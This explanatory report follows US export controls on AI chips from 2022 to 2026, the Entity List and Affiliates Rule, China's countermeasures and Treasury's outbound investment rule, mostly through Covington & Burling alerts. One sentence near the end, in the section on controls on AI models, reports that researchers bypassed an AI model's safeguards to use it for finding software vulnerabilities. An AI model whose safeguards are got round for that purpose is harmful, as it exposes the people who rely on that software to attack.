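# Covington &amp; Burling on AI chip export controls, outbound investment rules and foreign investment review

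## The firm, its client alerts and the chip controls that began in 2022

Covington & Burling is a Washington law firm that advises companies on how US national security law restricts trade and investment. It publishes much of its reading of that law in client alerts, which are public memoranda that explain new rules as general information, not legal advice. Since October 2022, many of these alerts have dealt with advanced chips and AI.

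The client alerts discuss three bodies of law. Export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces, govern which chips, machines, software and know-how companies may send abroad. The Treasury's outbound investment rule bans some US investments in Chinese chip, quantum and AI businesses and requires notice of others. In foreign investment review, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign investments in US businesses for national security risk.

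The firm's International Trade Controls practice produces the export control alerts, working alongside a CFIUS practice and a Global Public Policy team of more than 120 former diplomats and policymakers. Some of the alerts' authors used to run the agencies whose rules they now explain. Alan Estevez headed BIS under President Biden from 2022 to 2025, when it issued its main chip rules. Covington (2025) announced that Estevez, who is not a lawyer, was joining as a senior advisor, and DeRosa (2025), in *Covington Adds Commerce Dept. Undersecretary To DC Team*, reported the hire on 12 May. By October he was one of fourteen authors on an alert by Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues (2025), *U.S. Department of Commerce Expands End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates*.

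Covington knows the subject well and also sells advice on it, and every alert closes with an invitation to get in touch. In its brochure *Artificial Intelligence*, the firm reports more than 275 AI clients and offers them help with "achieving legislative and regulatory goals". The biographies in Wichterman, Ray and colleagues (2025), *Covington Tech Briefing Spotlight*, describe one adviser who counsels Fortune 500 companies on semiconductors and trade controls and another who plans clients' advocacy before Congress and the executive branch, but they don't name the clients. Clients act on the alerts, so the firm has a strong reason to get the text of a rule right. It has much less reason to tell them that a rule is simple, or that a policy they dislike is a good one, and the alerts on chips contain little about whether the controls are wise.

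### How the 2022 controls work

BIS announced the first chip controls on 7 October 2022, and within a week Covington published an alert calling them a "sweeping change" in controls on China. The alert is dense, but it contains nearly every concept a reader needs to understand the later rules.

An exporter starts by classifying its product under the Commerce Control List, where BIS gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The October rule created ECCN 3A090 for advanced chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them, and 3B090 for certain machines that deposit material on a chip during manufacture. Each entry has one or more reasons for control that determine which destinations need a licence. BIS used a "regional stability" reason specific to China for the new entries. It also created a lower tier, 3A991.p, for chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations a second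 or move at least 150 gigabytes a second to and from other chips. These chips are subject only to an anti-terrorism control, which does not by itself require a licence for China.

Factories in Asia make most advanced chips, so a control on goods leaving American ports would not cover them. The foreign direct product rule addresses this by extending the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, to foreign-made items that fall within both a product scope and a second scope concerning destination, user or use.

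The rule can cover a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes to the design of a company with no American ties. To fall within the product scope, the chip must have the performance that ECCN 3A090 describes, and it must either be the "direct product" of listed technology or software or come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a direct product. US-designed tools are so common in chip factories that an advanced chip will usually fall within this scope. The destination scope is met if the seller knows that the chip is going to China, or into a computer or similar product that is going there. If both scopes are met, the seller needs a US licence, even if the chip has never been in the United States. In 2022, this version of the rule did not apply to a sale to a data centre in Germany, because the sale fell outside the destination scope.

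BIS wrote a similar rule for foreign-made items going into Chinese supercomputers, which it defined as systems with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing power (100 thousand trillion operations a second) within 41,600 cubic feet. It wrote another for 28 named Chinese entities, including the AI company SenseTime and the camera maker Dahua. Covington noted that a supplier could give its customer a certificate stating whether an item was subject to the EAR, but that BIS did not consider the certificate sufficient due diligence on its own.

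End-use controls work differently, because the item hardly matters. From 7 October 2022 an exporter needed a licence to send *any* item subject to the EAR, down to a spare pump, if it knew that the item was for making chips at a Chinese factory above a certain level of sophistication. BIS set that level at:

- logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors (a three-dimensional design that advanced chips use);
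- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less;
- NAND flash, the storage memory in phones and drives, with 128 layers or more.

An exporter who does not know what the factory makes still needs a licence, but for a narrower set of goods: the equipment, materials, software and technology in the electronics category of the control list. The supercomputer control has a similar effect. A seller who could ship a 3A991 chip to an ordinary Chinese buyer without a licence needs one if the seller knows that the chip will go into a supercomputer.

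The limits on US persons are the least like ordinary export controls. "US persons" include American companies and their foreign branches, citizens and green-card holders wherever they live, and anyone present in the United States. From 12 October 2022 they needed a licence to ship, help to ship or service items for advanced chip production in China, even if the items were outside the EAR. An American engineer in Shanghai would need a licence to repair a wholly foreign machine at an advanced factory. BIS relied on an older power over support for weapons of mass destruction, reasoning that such work "could involve" such support.

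BIS can approve exports that require a licence, and its licence review policy sets the standard for judging applications. For most of these controls, the policy was a presumption of denial. BIS made an exception for buyers in China with headquarters in the United States or certain partner countries, whose applications it would consider case by case. A South Korean company's factory in China therefore had a better chance of approval than a Chinese-owned one. The exception did not apply to supercomputers. BIS also issued a temporary general licence, valid until 7 April 2023, that let companies not from China or certain other countries keep assembling and testing controlled chips in China for customers elsewhere.

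### The A100, the A800 and the October 2023 rule

Covington's summary of ECCN 3A090 gives only one threshold, a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips, and applies it to "certain" chips. Under the entry that BIS published in the Federal Register, a chip was controlled only if it also had a processing performance of at least 4,800, measured as trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Someone who read only the alert could have worried that the control covered network switch chips, which move large amounts of data but do little arithmetic.

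Nvidia's A100, then the standard processor for training AI models, met both the computing-power and link-speed thresholds. It performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second (624 × 8 = 4,992), and its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then brought out the A800 for the Chinese market, with the same computing power and slower links.

| | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing performance | 4,992 | 4,992 |
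| Transfer rate | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| October 2022: at least 4,800 *and* at least 600 GB/s | Controlled | Not controlled |
| October 2023: at least 4,800 | Controlled | Controlled |

The transfer rate had been reasonable to measure, since training a large model requires linking thousands of chips. But chipmakers could easily lower the rate without changing the part of the chip that does the computing.

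BIS responded in a package of three new rules released on 17 October 2023, according to Gibson Dunn's *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023). Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) identifies the central change as the removal, from 17 November, of interconnect bandwidth as a test for restricted chips. Processing performance, renamed total processing performance (TPP), was now enough by itself to restrict a chip at 4,800 or above, which brought the A800 under the controls.

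Dropping one test would still have let buyers avoid the 4,800 TPP threshold by linking many smaller chips. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It controlled any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. For example, a 250-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 1,600 has a density of 6.4 and is controlled, although three of them would be needed to reach 4,800. BIS put a band of less dense chips into a second paragraph, 3A090.b, with somewhat easier terms.

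Covington issued alerts on the October 2023 rule and on a further revision in March 2024, and later described the two as having "expanded and revised" the 2022 controls. That description is fair for the A800. BIS kept the basic structure of the 2022 controls and changed the specifics.

### Memory and machines: the December 2024 rule

By late 2024 BIS had turned to the parts and tools that China would need to make such processors itself. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) covers the rule of 2 December 2024. The rule took effect that day, but companies had until 31 December to comply with most of it.

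One half concerned high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. BIS controlled stacks with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which covered every HBM stack then in production. It applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (a group that includes China), and a presumption of approval for others. HBM already inside a processor counts as part of the processor, so only the processor's thresholds apply.

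The other half concerned chipmaking equipment, for which BIS extended the foreign direct product rule in a way that Covington described as new. Previously, the rule had depended on whether the foreign-made item, or the plant that made it, derived from US technology. Now it was enough for the item to contain something from such a plant. For example, a company in Asia might build an etching machine with no American parts or designs, but with one controller chip from a factory that uses US-designed tools. Covington concluded that such a machine would probably fall within the rule's product scope, and BIS told exporters to treat the presence of a single chip as a warning sign that it did.

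Two new rules used this test. The first applied to certain advanced equipment bound for China, Macau and the other embargoed countries. The second applied to a wider range of equipment when any of 16 specially marked Chinese entities, including the chipmaker SMIC and some of its affiliates, was involved. To accommodate its partners, BIS exempted shipments from listed countries and, in some cases, from countries with equivalent controls, unless the shipper was Chinese-owned. On the same day, it created a licence exception for factories on the Entity List that it had found were not making advanced chips, though only one factory qualified.

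BIS also rewrote its 2022 definition of advanced DRAM, replacing the 18-nanometre test with one based on memory cell area (less than 0.0019 square micrometres) or memory density (more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre). As in the A800 episode, the regulator's choice of measure affects which chips are controlled.

Covington found what it took to be a drafting error in a temporary licence for HBM. As written, the licence lifted a requirement that did not apply to HBM and left in place the one that did. The firm explained what BIS had probably meant and said a correction might follow, which would matter to a company about to ship memory under that licence. The alert also contains an error. It places the new HBM licence exception in section 744.25 of the EAR, but BIS put it in section 740.25, with the other exceptions. Neither point changes the overall understanding of the rule, but they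 are fair examples of how the alerts help clients and why a client would still check the rule's text.

The controls have kept growing since. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and later dropped it, and in 2026 it changed its policy on licences for China. Another rule has covered remote access to chips in data centres since 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes that rule.

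### The Entity List and the Affiliates Rule

Unlike classification, which applies to items, the Entity List restricts exports to particular parties. It names foreign companies, institutes and individuals to whom exporters may not send all or specified items subject to the EAR without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. In December 2024 BIS added 140 entities in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

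BIS sets the licence review policy separately for each entry on the Entity List, so two listed companies can face different terms. For SMIC, it presumed denial except for items used to make chips on 200-millimetre wafers, an older format, at a 200-millimetre plant, which it would judge case by case. For three SMIC affiliates, it presumed denial without exception. BIS also uses footnotes on the list to apply particular foreign direct product rules. Footnote 1 covers Huawei and many of its affiliates, footnote 4 the supercomputer-related entities of 2022, and footnote 5 the 16 entities of 2024.

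In 2022 Covington also noted a new rule in which BIS clarified that it could add a company to the list if the company's government persistently blocked US checks on how buyers were using American goods. BIS officials had complained that July of trouble arranging such checks with China's Ministry of Commerce, and the firm read the rule as a signal that BIS was prepared to act if the trouble continued.

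The list had a weakness in how it treated subsidiaries. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that, under the old standard, the restrictions applied to the listed company and any part of it that was not legally distinct, such as a branch. A legally separate subsidiary was free to buy unless BIS listed it too, and a listed company could set up a new subsidiary much faster than BIS could find and list it.

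BIS closed that route on 29 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, 2025). The rule automatically applied the same restrictions to any company that listed entities owned by at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. BIS added together the stakes of different listed owners, so if one listed company held 30 percent of a chip distributor and another held 25 percent, the distributor was restricted even though neither controlled it and it was not on any list itself. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls* notes that the rule also covered companies owned by parties on the Military End-User List and by some of those under Treasury sanctions. An exporter that knew of a listed owner had to find out the size of the stake. If it could not, it needed a licence or had to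 resolve the doubt some other way.

Stephen Bartenstein, a trade controls lawyer at Covington, told a client briefing on 24 September 2025 that BIS might extend the Entity List to companies owned 50 percent or more by listed parties. BIS did so five days later. Wichterman and colleagues later summarized the rule as covering non-US entities owned at that level by parties on the Entity List "and certain other restricted party lists", which matches the rule's text.

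The rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade deal between the United States and China, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year as Part of the* (2025). On 5 November 2026, five days before the rule was due to return, BIS filed a second postponement, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which runs through 10 January 2027. As of December 2026, the old standard applies, and a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company is not restricted solely because of who owns it. Companies that built ownership checks in the autumn of 2025 have had little legal use for them since, but may need them again at a few weeks' notice.

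### China's response

Covington's first alert also predicted that China "may take some time" to digest the rules because they were so complex. It mentioned China's Countering Foreign Sanctions Law as a possible response. According to the alert, China had so far used that law against non-governmental organisations, state-linked figures and arms makers over Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Taiwan, but not against companies for routine compliance with trade controls.

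China made a formal complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, two months after the rules. Its more damaging response came in July 2023, when it announced licence requirements for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use and that come mostly from China. The nine-month gap fits Covington's forecast of "some time", though almost any delay would have fitted such a loose phrase. Covington was also right not to make too much of the sanctions law, since China responded with export controls of its own.

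The reason Covington gave now looks less convincing. The December 2024 rule was at least as complicated as the 2022 rule, yet China retaliated the next day, so complexity does not seem to have slowed its response. More likely, China had no comparable tool ready in 2022 but had one by 2024. The firm's alert on the December 2024 rule reported new Chinese controls on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and a ban on exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. The alert's word "controls" understated the restrictions on the minerals, since China had said that in principle it would not permit those exports to the United States.

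Both governments have since bargained with their controls. When BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025, China undertook to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. National Law Review's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes this as in effect removing some controls that dated from 2023. On 24 November 2026 China extended its suspension of some of the measures until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The suspension had been due to expire three days later, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). Unless one side acts before then, the American and Chinese suspensions will end within three weeks of each other.

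## The AI Diffusion Rule, its abandonment and the 2026 licences for China

BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in a press release, whereas it suspended the Affiliates Rule through a formal notice with an end date. The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for the next eighteen months, but BIS declined to enforce it. To follow the law in that period, an exporter had to distinguish between a licence requirement, an exception to it, the policy for reviewing applications, and a decision not to enforce.

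If a dealer wants to ship Nvidia H100s to a data centre in Poland, a licence requirement means it needs permission from BIS. A licence exception lets it ship without applying if the sale meets set conditions. If no exception fits, the dealer has to apply, and the licence review policy indicates how likely BIS is to agree. A decision not to enforce leaves these rules in place, but BIS has announced that it will not act against sales made without a required licence. Officials can reverse that decision without writing a new rule.

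### What the rule required

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, and Covington published an alert on it the following week. Until then, a German company could usually buy advanced chips without a US licence. The rule required a licence for every destination. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to all destinations, so the requirement covered chips made abroad with US tools. How BIS reviewed a licence application depended on which of three tiers the buyer fell into.

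| | Countries | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The United States and 18 others, including Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the UK | Presumption of approval |
| Tier 2 | All countries not in the other tiers, such as Poland, India, Singapore and Brazil | Presumption of approval up to a national cap, then denial |
| Tier 3 | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | Presumption of denial |

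Headquarters mattered as well as location. The London office of a Chinese company faced a presumption of denial, though London is in Tier 1.

BIS set the cap for each Tier 2 country at 790 million total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 15,832, so the cap allowed about 50,000 H100s. Companies were already building single clusters of 100,000. A country that gave the US government satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips could have its cap raised by up to 100 percent.

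Large cloud companies headquartered in Tier 1 could apply to become "universal" validated end users. After vetting, they could equip data centres anywhere outside Tier 3 without a licence for each shipment, but had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in Tier 1 and no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. Covington mentioned these "geographic allocations" but left out the figures, which a cloud company would have wanted. A "national" validated end user, from Tier 1 or Tier 2, received its own cap for each country. Chips bought under either status did not count towards a country's overall cap, so that cap would have mostly affected buyers too small or too new to go through vetting.

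The main exceptions covered small orders, manufacturers, and allied companies buying chips for use in allied countries. The manufacturing exception let a private company in Malaysia receive advanced chips to package them, but not to train a model on them. The small-order exception allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, outside the national cap. A Brazilian university could have used it to buy directly from an exporter, but not through a distributor.

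The rule also brought AI models under export control for the first time. A new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. BIS excluded published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so the control would have covered fewer closed models whenever someone released a stronger open model. BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for recipients headquartered outside Tier 1. The control also covered weights that a foreign laboratory produced on controlled American chips, so a London company could have needed a US licence to send its own model to Singapore.

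Covington's quotation of the definition of "operations" starts too late, at "any subsequent training, such as fine-tuning". Read literally, the excerpt would exclude the main training run, which accounts for most of the operations. A client with a model near the threshold would have needed the full text.

Renting out computing power raised a different problem, because the chips never leave the data centre. BIS warned that if a cloud provider helped a company from outside Tier 1 train a model above the threshold, there was a "substantial risk" that the customer would export the weights without a licence and that the provider would have aided a violation. The provider was supposed to ask about the customer's plans and either apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so.

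The companion due diligence rule addressed chip factories. A factory may not know what a customer's chip is for, and a customer may lie. BIS therefore told factories and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, fell under ECCN 3A090.a and was for data centres. They could overcome the presumption in three ways:

- an approved or authorised designer attested that the chip's performance was below the thresholds;
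- the factory packaged the chip itself outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attested that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors;
- an approved packaging company gave the same attestation.

An H100 has 80 billion transistors. The limits BIS set for chips without high-bandwidth memory are somewhat higher for later years. In the same week, BIS added the Chinese chip designer Sophgo to the Entity List, citing, among other reasons, a risk of diversion to Huawei.

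Exporters were to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. Covington gave 25 January 2026 as the start date for some security duties, which looks like a slip. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the start date at 365 days after publication, which is 15 January 2026, and Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives the same date. If the duties had come into force, a data centre operator relying on Covington's date would have been out of compliance for ten days.

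### Eighteen months without enforcement

The Biden administration argued that the rule would keep the most advanced AI from malicious actors while still allowing sales to buyers who accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Controls on sales to China do little to stop a smuggler who buys in a third country or a Chinese company that rents chips there. Worldwide licensing would have given BIS a record of where the chips went, and the caps would have kept the largest clusters in allied countries.

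The Trump administration replied that the rule would stifle American innovation, burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The complaint about status had some merit, since Poland and Portugal are NATO allies and share a single market with Germany, yet BIS put them in the same tier as countries with no US alliance.

On 13 May 2025, two days before compliance was due, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, replace it at some point and not enforce it in the meantime. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS warned in guidance issued the same day that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend processors, risked violating US export controls and could lead to fines or imprisonment. BIS also warned companies about letting Chinese developers train models on American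 chips, and advised them on how to spot diversion.

Some lawyers treated the announcement as the end of the rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance* (2025) told readers that BIS had "rescinded" it. Covington does not seem to have published an alert on the announcement at the time, but its later account was more exact. As Covington (2026) explained in January of that year, the advanced chips "remain subject to a worldwide license requirement", which the administration had said it would not enforce. BIS still enforced the requirement for China and certain other groups of countries, and for companies with Chinese headquarters wherever they were. (The firm dated the announcement to 15 May, which was the compliance date.)

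Exporters were less sure whether they needed a licence to supply Chinese companies outside China. The requirement dated from 2023, but BIS had moved it to another section of the EAR as part of the AI Diffusion Rule (Holland & Knight, 2026), so it was unclear whether the decision not to enforce that rule also covered the requirement. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that a licence was still necessary, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Clients who had followed Covington's January alert would already have been applying for one.

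Pillsbury reports that in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release was itself a "rule". Federal agencies have to submit rules to Congress.

BIS sent a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS did not formally rescind the Diffusion Rule until it issued the remote-access rule of 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, but kept the manufacturing exception and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS also kept the due diligence presumption and made it harder to overcome for some chips.

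The same rule restored some of the controls it rescinded. BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, all former Tier 2 countries, because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A separate control applies worldwide when an exporter knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), or about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. A Malaysian operator that already rents out that much to a Chinese customer has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

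The new rule has no national caps and leaves most former Tier 2 countries alone, but it rests on the Biden administration's main premise, that controls on direct sales to China are not enough. According to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, the rule came a week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

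### The January 2026 licensing rule

The administration left the worldwide requirement unenforced and also eased its review policy for China. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but under the rule BIS reviews applications for some chips case by case instead of presuming denial.

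A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The manufacturers' specifications give these results:

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Review policy for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 GB/s | Presumption of denial |

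The MI325X passes the computing test by less than 1 percent, so BIS probably set the limit with that chip in mind.

Only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau qualify. Shipments from a third country and sales to Chinese companies' operations outside China and Macau still face a presumption of denial. As a result, Alibaba has a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

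The exporter must also certify that the sale won't delay any US order or take factory capacity from chips for US users, and that China and Macau will receive no more than half of the computing power that US customers have bought in the same product. If Nvidia has sold a million H200s in the United States, it can send at most 500,000 to China and Macau. The cap also blocks chips designed only for China, like the A800, because with no US sales their limit is zero.

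Covington described the cap as applying to chips "exported under the license", which could suggest that the 50 percent limit applies to each licence separately. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to aggregate shipments of the product to China and Macau, so earlier exports should count toward the cap.

The exporter must also certify that the chips are not for military use and that no Entity List company will receive them or use them remotely. It must describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and list remote users from eight jurisdictions, including China, Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer won't pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users. Much of this information comes from the Chinese buyer, and BIS has limited means of checking it once the chips have arrived.

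Before each shipment, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample there. On 14 January the president imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of similar chips, except those that help build up the US technology supply chain. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so, as Covington pointed out, a chip bound for China would "presumably" enter the United States for testing and incur the duty on the way. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government takes its 25 percent at import.

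### Objections and bills in Congress

The strongest opposition came from both Republicans and Democrats. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that with free access to Nvidia's chips China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Warren objected that the chips could have military uses and demanded the licensing records.

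BIS answered that the conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States and would protect American supply. The volume cap serves that purpose, but it is set relative to American purchases, so if those double, the amount China may buy doubles too. The cap also doesn't restrict how the Chinese army might use any chips it obtains. That restriction depends on the certifications.

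Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries. His committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post arguing that the act "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China", according to ArcaMax. The committee has also approved the Chip Security Act, which covers security practices for exported chips, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. The full House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which BIS has now partly done by rule.

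### What China bought

By January 2026, China had reportedly told companies that it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as university research. Covington ended its alert that month by warning that, if the policy persisted, Chinese regulators rather than American ones might block many of the sales.

Events supported this for about seven months. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Yet Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

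*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China partly relented in August, letting ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s case by case. Most of each company's American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, still had to stay outside the mainland. In its third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper line, which includes the H200. Those shipments have since stopped, and Nvidia's forecasts include no more of them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

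The licence records became public on 19 November. Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Divided among all the approved chips, Nvidia's $2.4 billion comes to about $2,700 each. An H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so most of the approved chips have probably not been delivered. Covington was right that a BIS licence would not be enough to make a sale, though Chinese import policy may not explain the whole gap between approvals and deliveries.

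Alibaba and Tencent were among the approved buyers, although both are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The January rule excludes parties on the Entity List and certain sanctions lists, as well as "military end users", which the EAR defines separately, but it does not exclude companies on the Pentagon's list.

### Controls on AI models

With ECCN 4E091 gone, the EAR has no general licence requirement specific to model weights, but the government has still restricted individual models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the order forced it to withdraw both models from all users. The department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, according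 to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), though Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to US organisations the government had approved.

The June order went further than 4E091 would have, because it stopped foreign nationals from using the models at all. The 2025 control applied to transfers of the weights, exempted permanent employees of American and allied companies, and let foreign customers use a model over the internet. That same month the president signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for developers to let the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

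## Limits on US investment in Chinese AI

Export controls do not stop an American venture fund from buying a stake in a Chinese AI laboratory, because the deal need not transfer any chips, machines or software. The laboratory still gains money, and often advice, contacts and a reputation that helps it hire and raise more money. In August 2023 President Biden ordered the Treasury to restrict such investments, and the resulting outbound investment rule took effect on 2 January 2025. The rule bans some transactions and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others within 30 days of completing them. The Treasury does not approve notified deals, and an investor may receive only an electronic receipt.

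Covington's *Treasury Department Issues Final Rule to Implement Outbound Investment Executive Order* (2024) came out a week after Treasury issued the final rule. It describes Biden's order as the first attempt by any major Western democracy to control outbound investment for national security reasons, which is an overstatement because President Trump had barred Americans from buying securities in companies with ties to China's military in November 2020. But Trump's order applied to a list of named companies, while Biden's restricted investment by type of business, so investors have to work out for themselves whether a company is covered.

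### The main definitions

The rule applies to US persons, a term with much the same meaning as in the 2022 chip controls. A US person must also take "all reasonable steps" to keep foreign companies it controls from making banned investments, and must notify Treasury when those companies make notifiable ones. Control usually means holding more than 50 percent of the votes, though a fund's general partner or investment adviser also counts as controlling the fund.

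Covered transactions include equity purchases, loans that carry a share of profits or a board seat, joint ventures, the purchase or development of operations in China for a listed activity, and some stakes in foreign funds. Treasury exempted publicly traded securities, so an American can buy Alibaba shares on the New York Stock Exchange but might break the law by joining a private funding round at a start-up that does the same work.

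In the simplest case, a covered foreign person is a Chinese company that itself engages in a listed chip, quantum or AI activity. A company based anywhere counts as Chinese if Chinese persons hold at least 50 percent of it. Treasury set no minimum level of activity, so a Chinese carmaker with one small team training a listed model would qualify.

A parent company does not qualify just because its subsidiary does such work. It qualifies if it has a stake, a board seat or contractual power in companies of this kind and they account for more than 50 percent of its revenue, net income, capital expenditure or operating expenses. Treasury adds together the contributions of all such companies that each contribute at least $50,000 a year to the measure in question.

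Suppose a Singapore holding company owns part of a Chinese chip designer and part of a Chinese AI developer. Of its $100 million in revenue, $30 million comes from the chip designer and $25 million from the AI developer. The total is 55 percent, so the holding company is a covered foreign person. If the AI developer brought in only $15 million, revenue alone would not make the holding company a covered foreign person, but an American investor would still have to check the other three measures.

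The rule generally applies only if the US person knows that the other party is a covered foreign person. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability and anything that "a reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have turned up. Treasury looks at what the investor asked, which contractual assurances it sought and whether it ignored warning signs. An investor who asks a start-up how much computing power it used, gets an evasive answer and invests anyway could not easily claim ignorance. An investor who learns the truth only after the deal must report it within 30 days.

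### Beyond investment and beyond China

Covington told clients that the rule goes "much further" than investment and in effect regulates what companies may do in China. For example, an American robotics company that sets up its own laboratory in Shenzhen to train AI models may be creating a covered foreign person, which is a covered transaction even though the company isn't investing in another business. Covington's description fits new operations better than existing ones, because Treasury exempted transactions between a US parent and its foreign subsidiary that maintain activities the subsidiary already had under way when the rule took effect.

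The ownership test extends the rule to companies outside China. If Chinese citizens living in Shanghai own half of a chip designer in California, an American investment in it may be illegal or require notice to Treasury. The rule also forbids a US person to "knowingly direct" a foreign company into a deal that would be illegal for an American. An American partner at a Paris fund must stay out of the recommendation, documents and negotiations for such a deal, but the fund can still go ahead with it.

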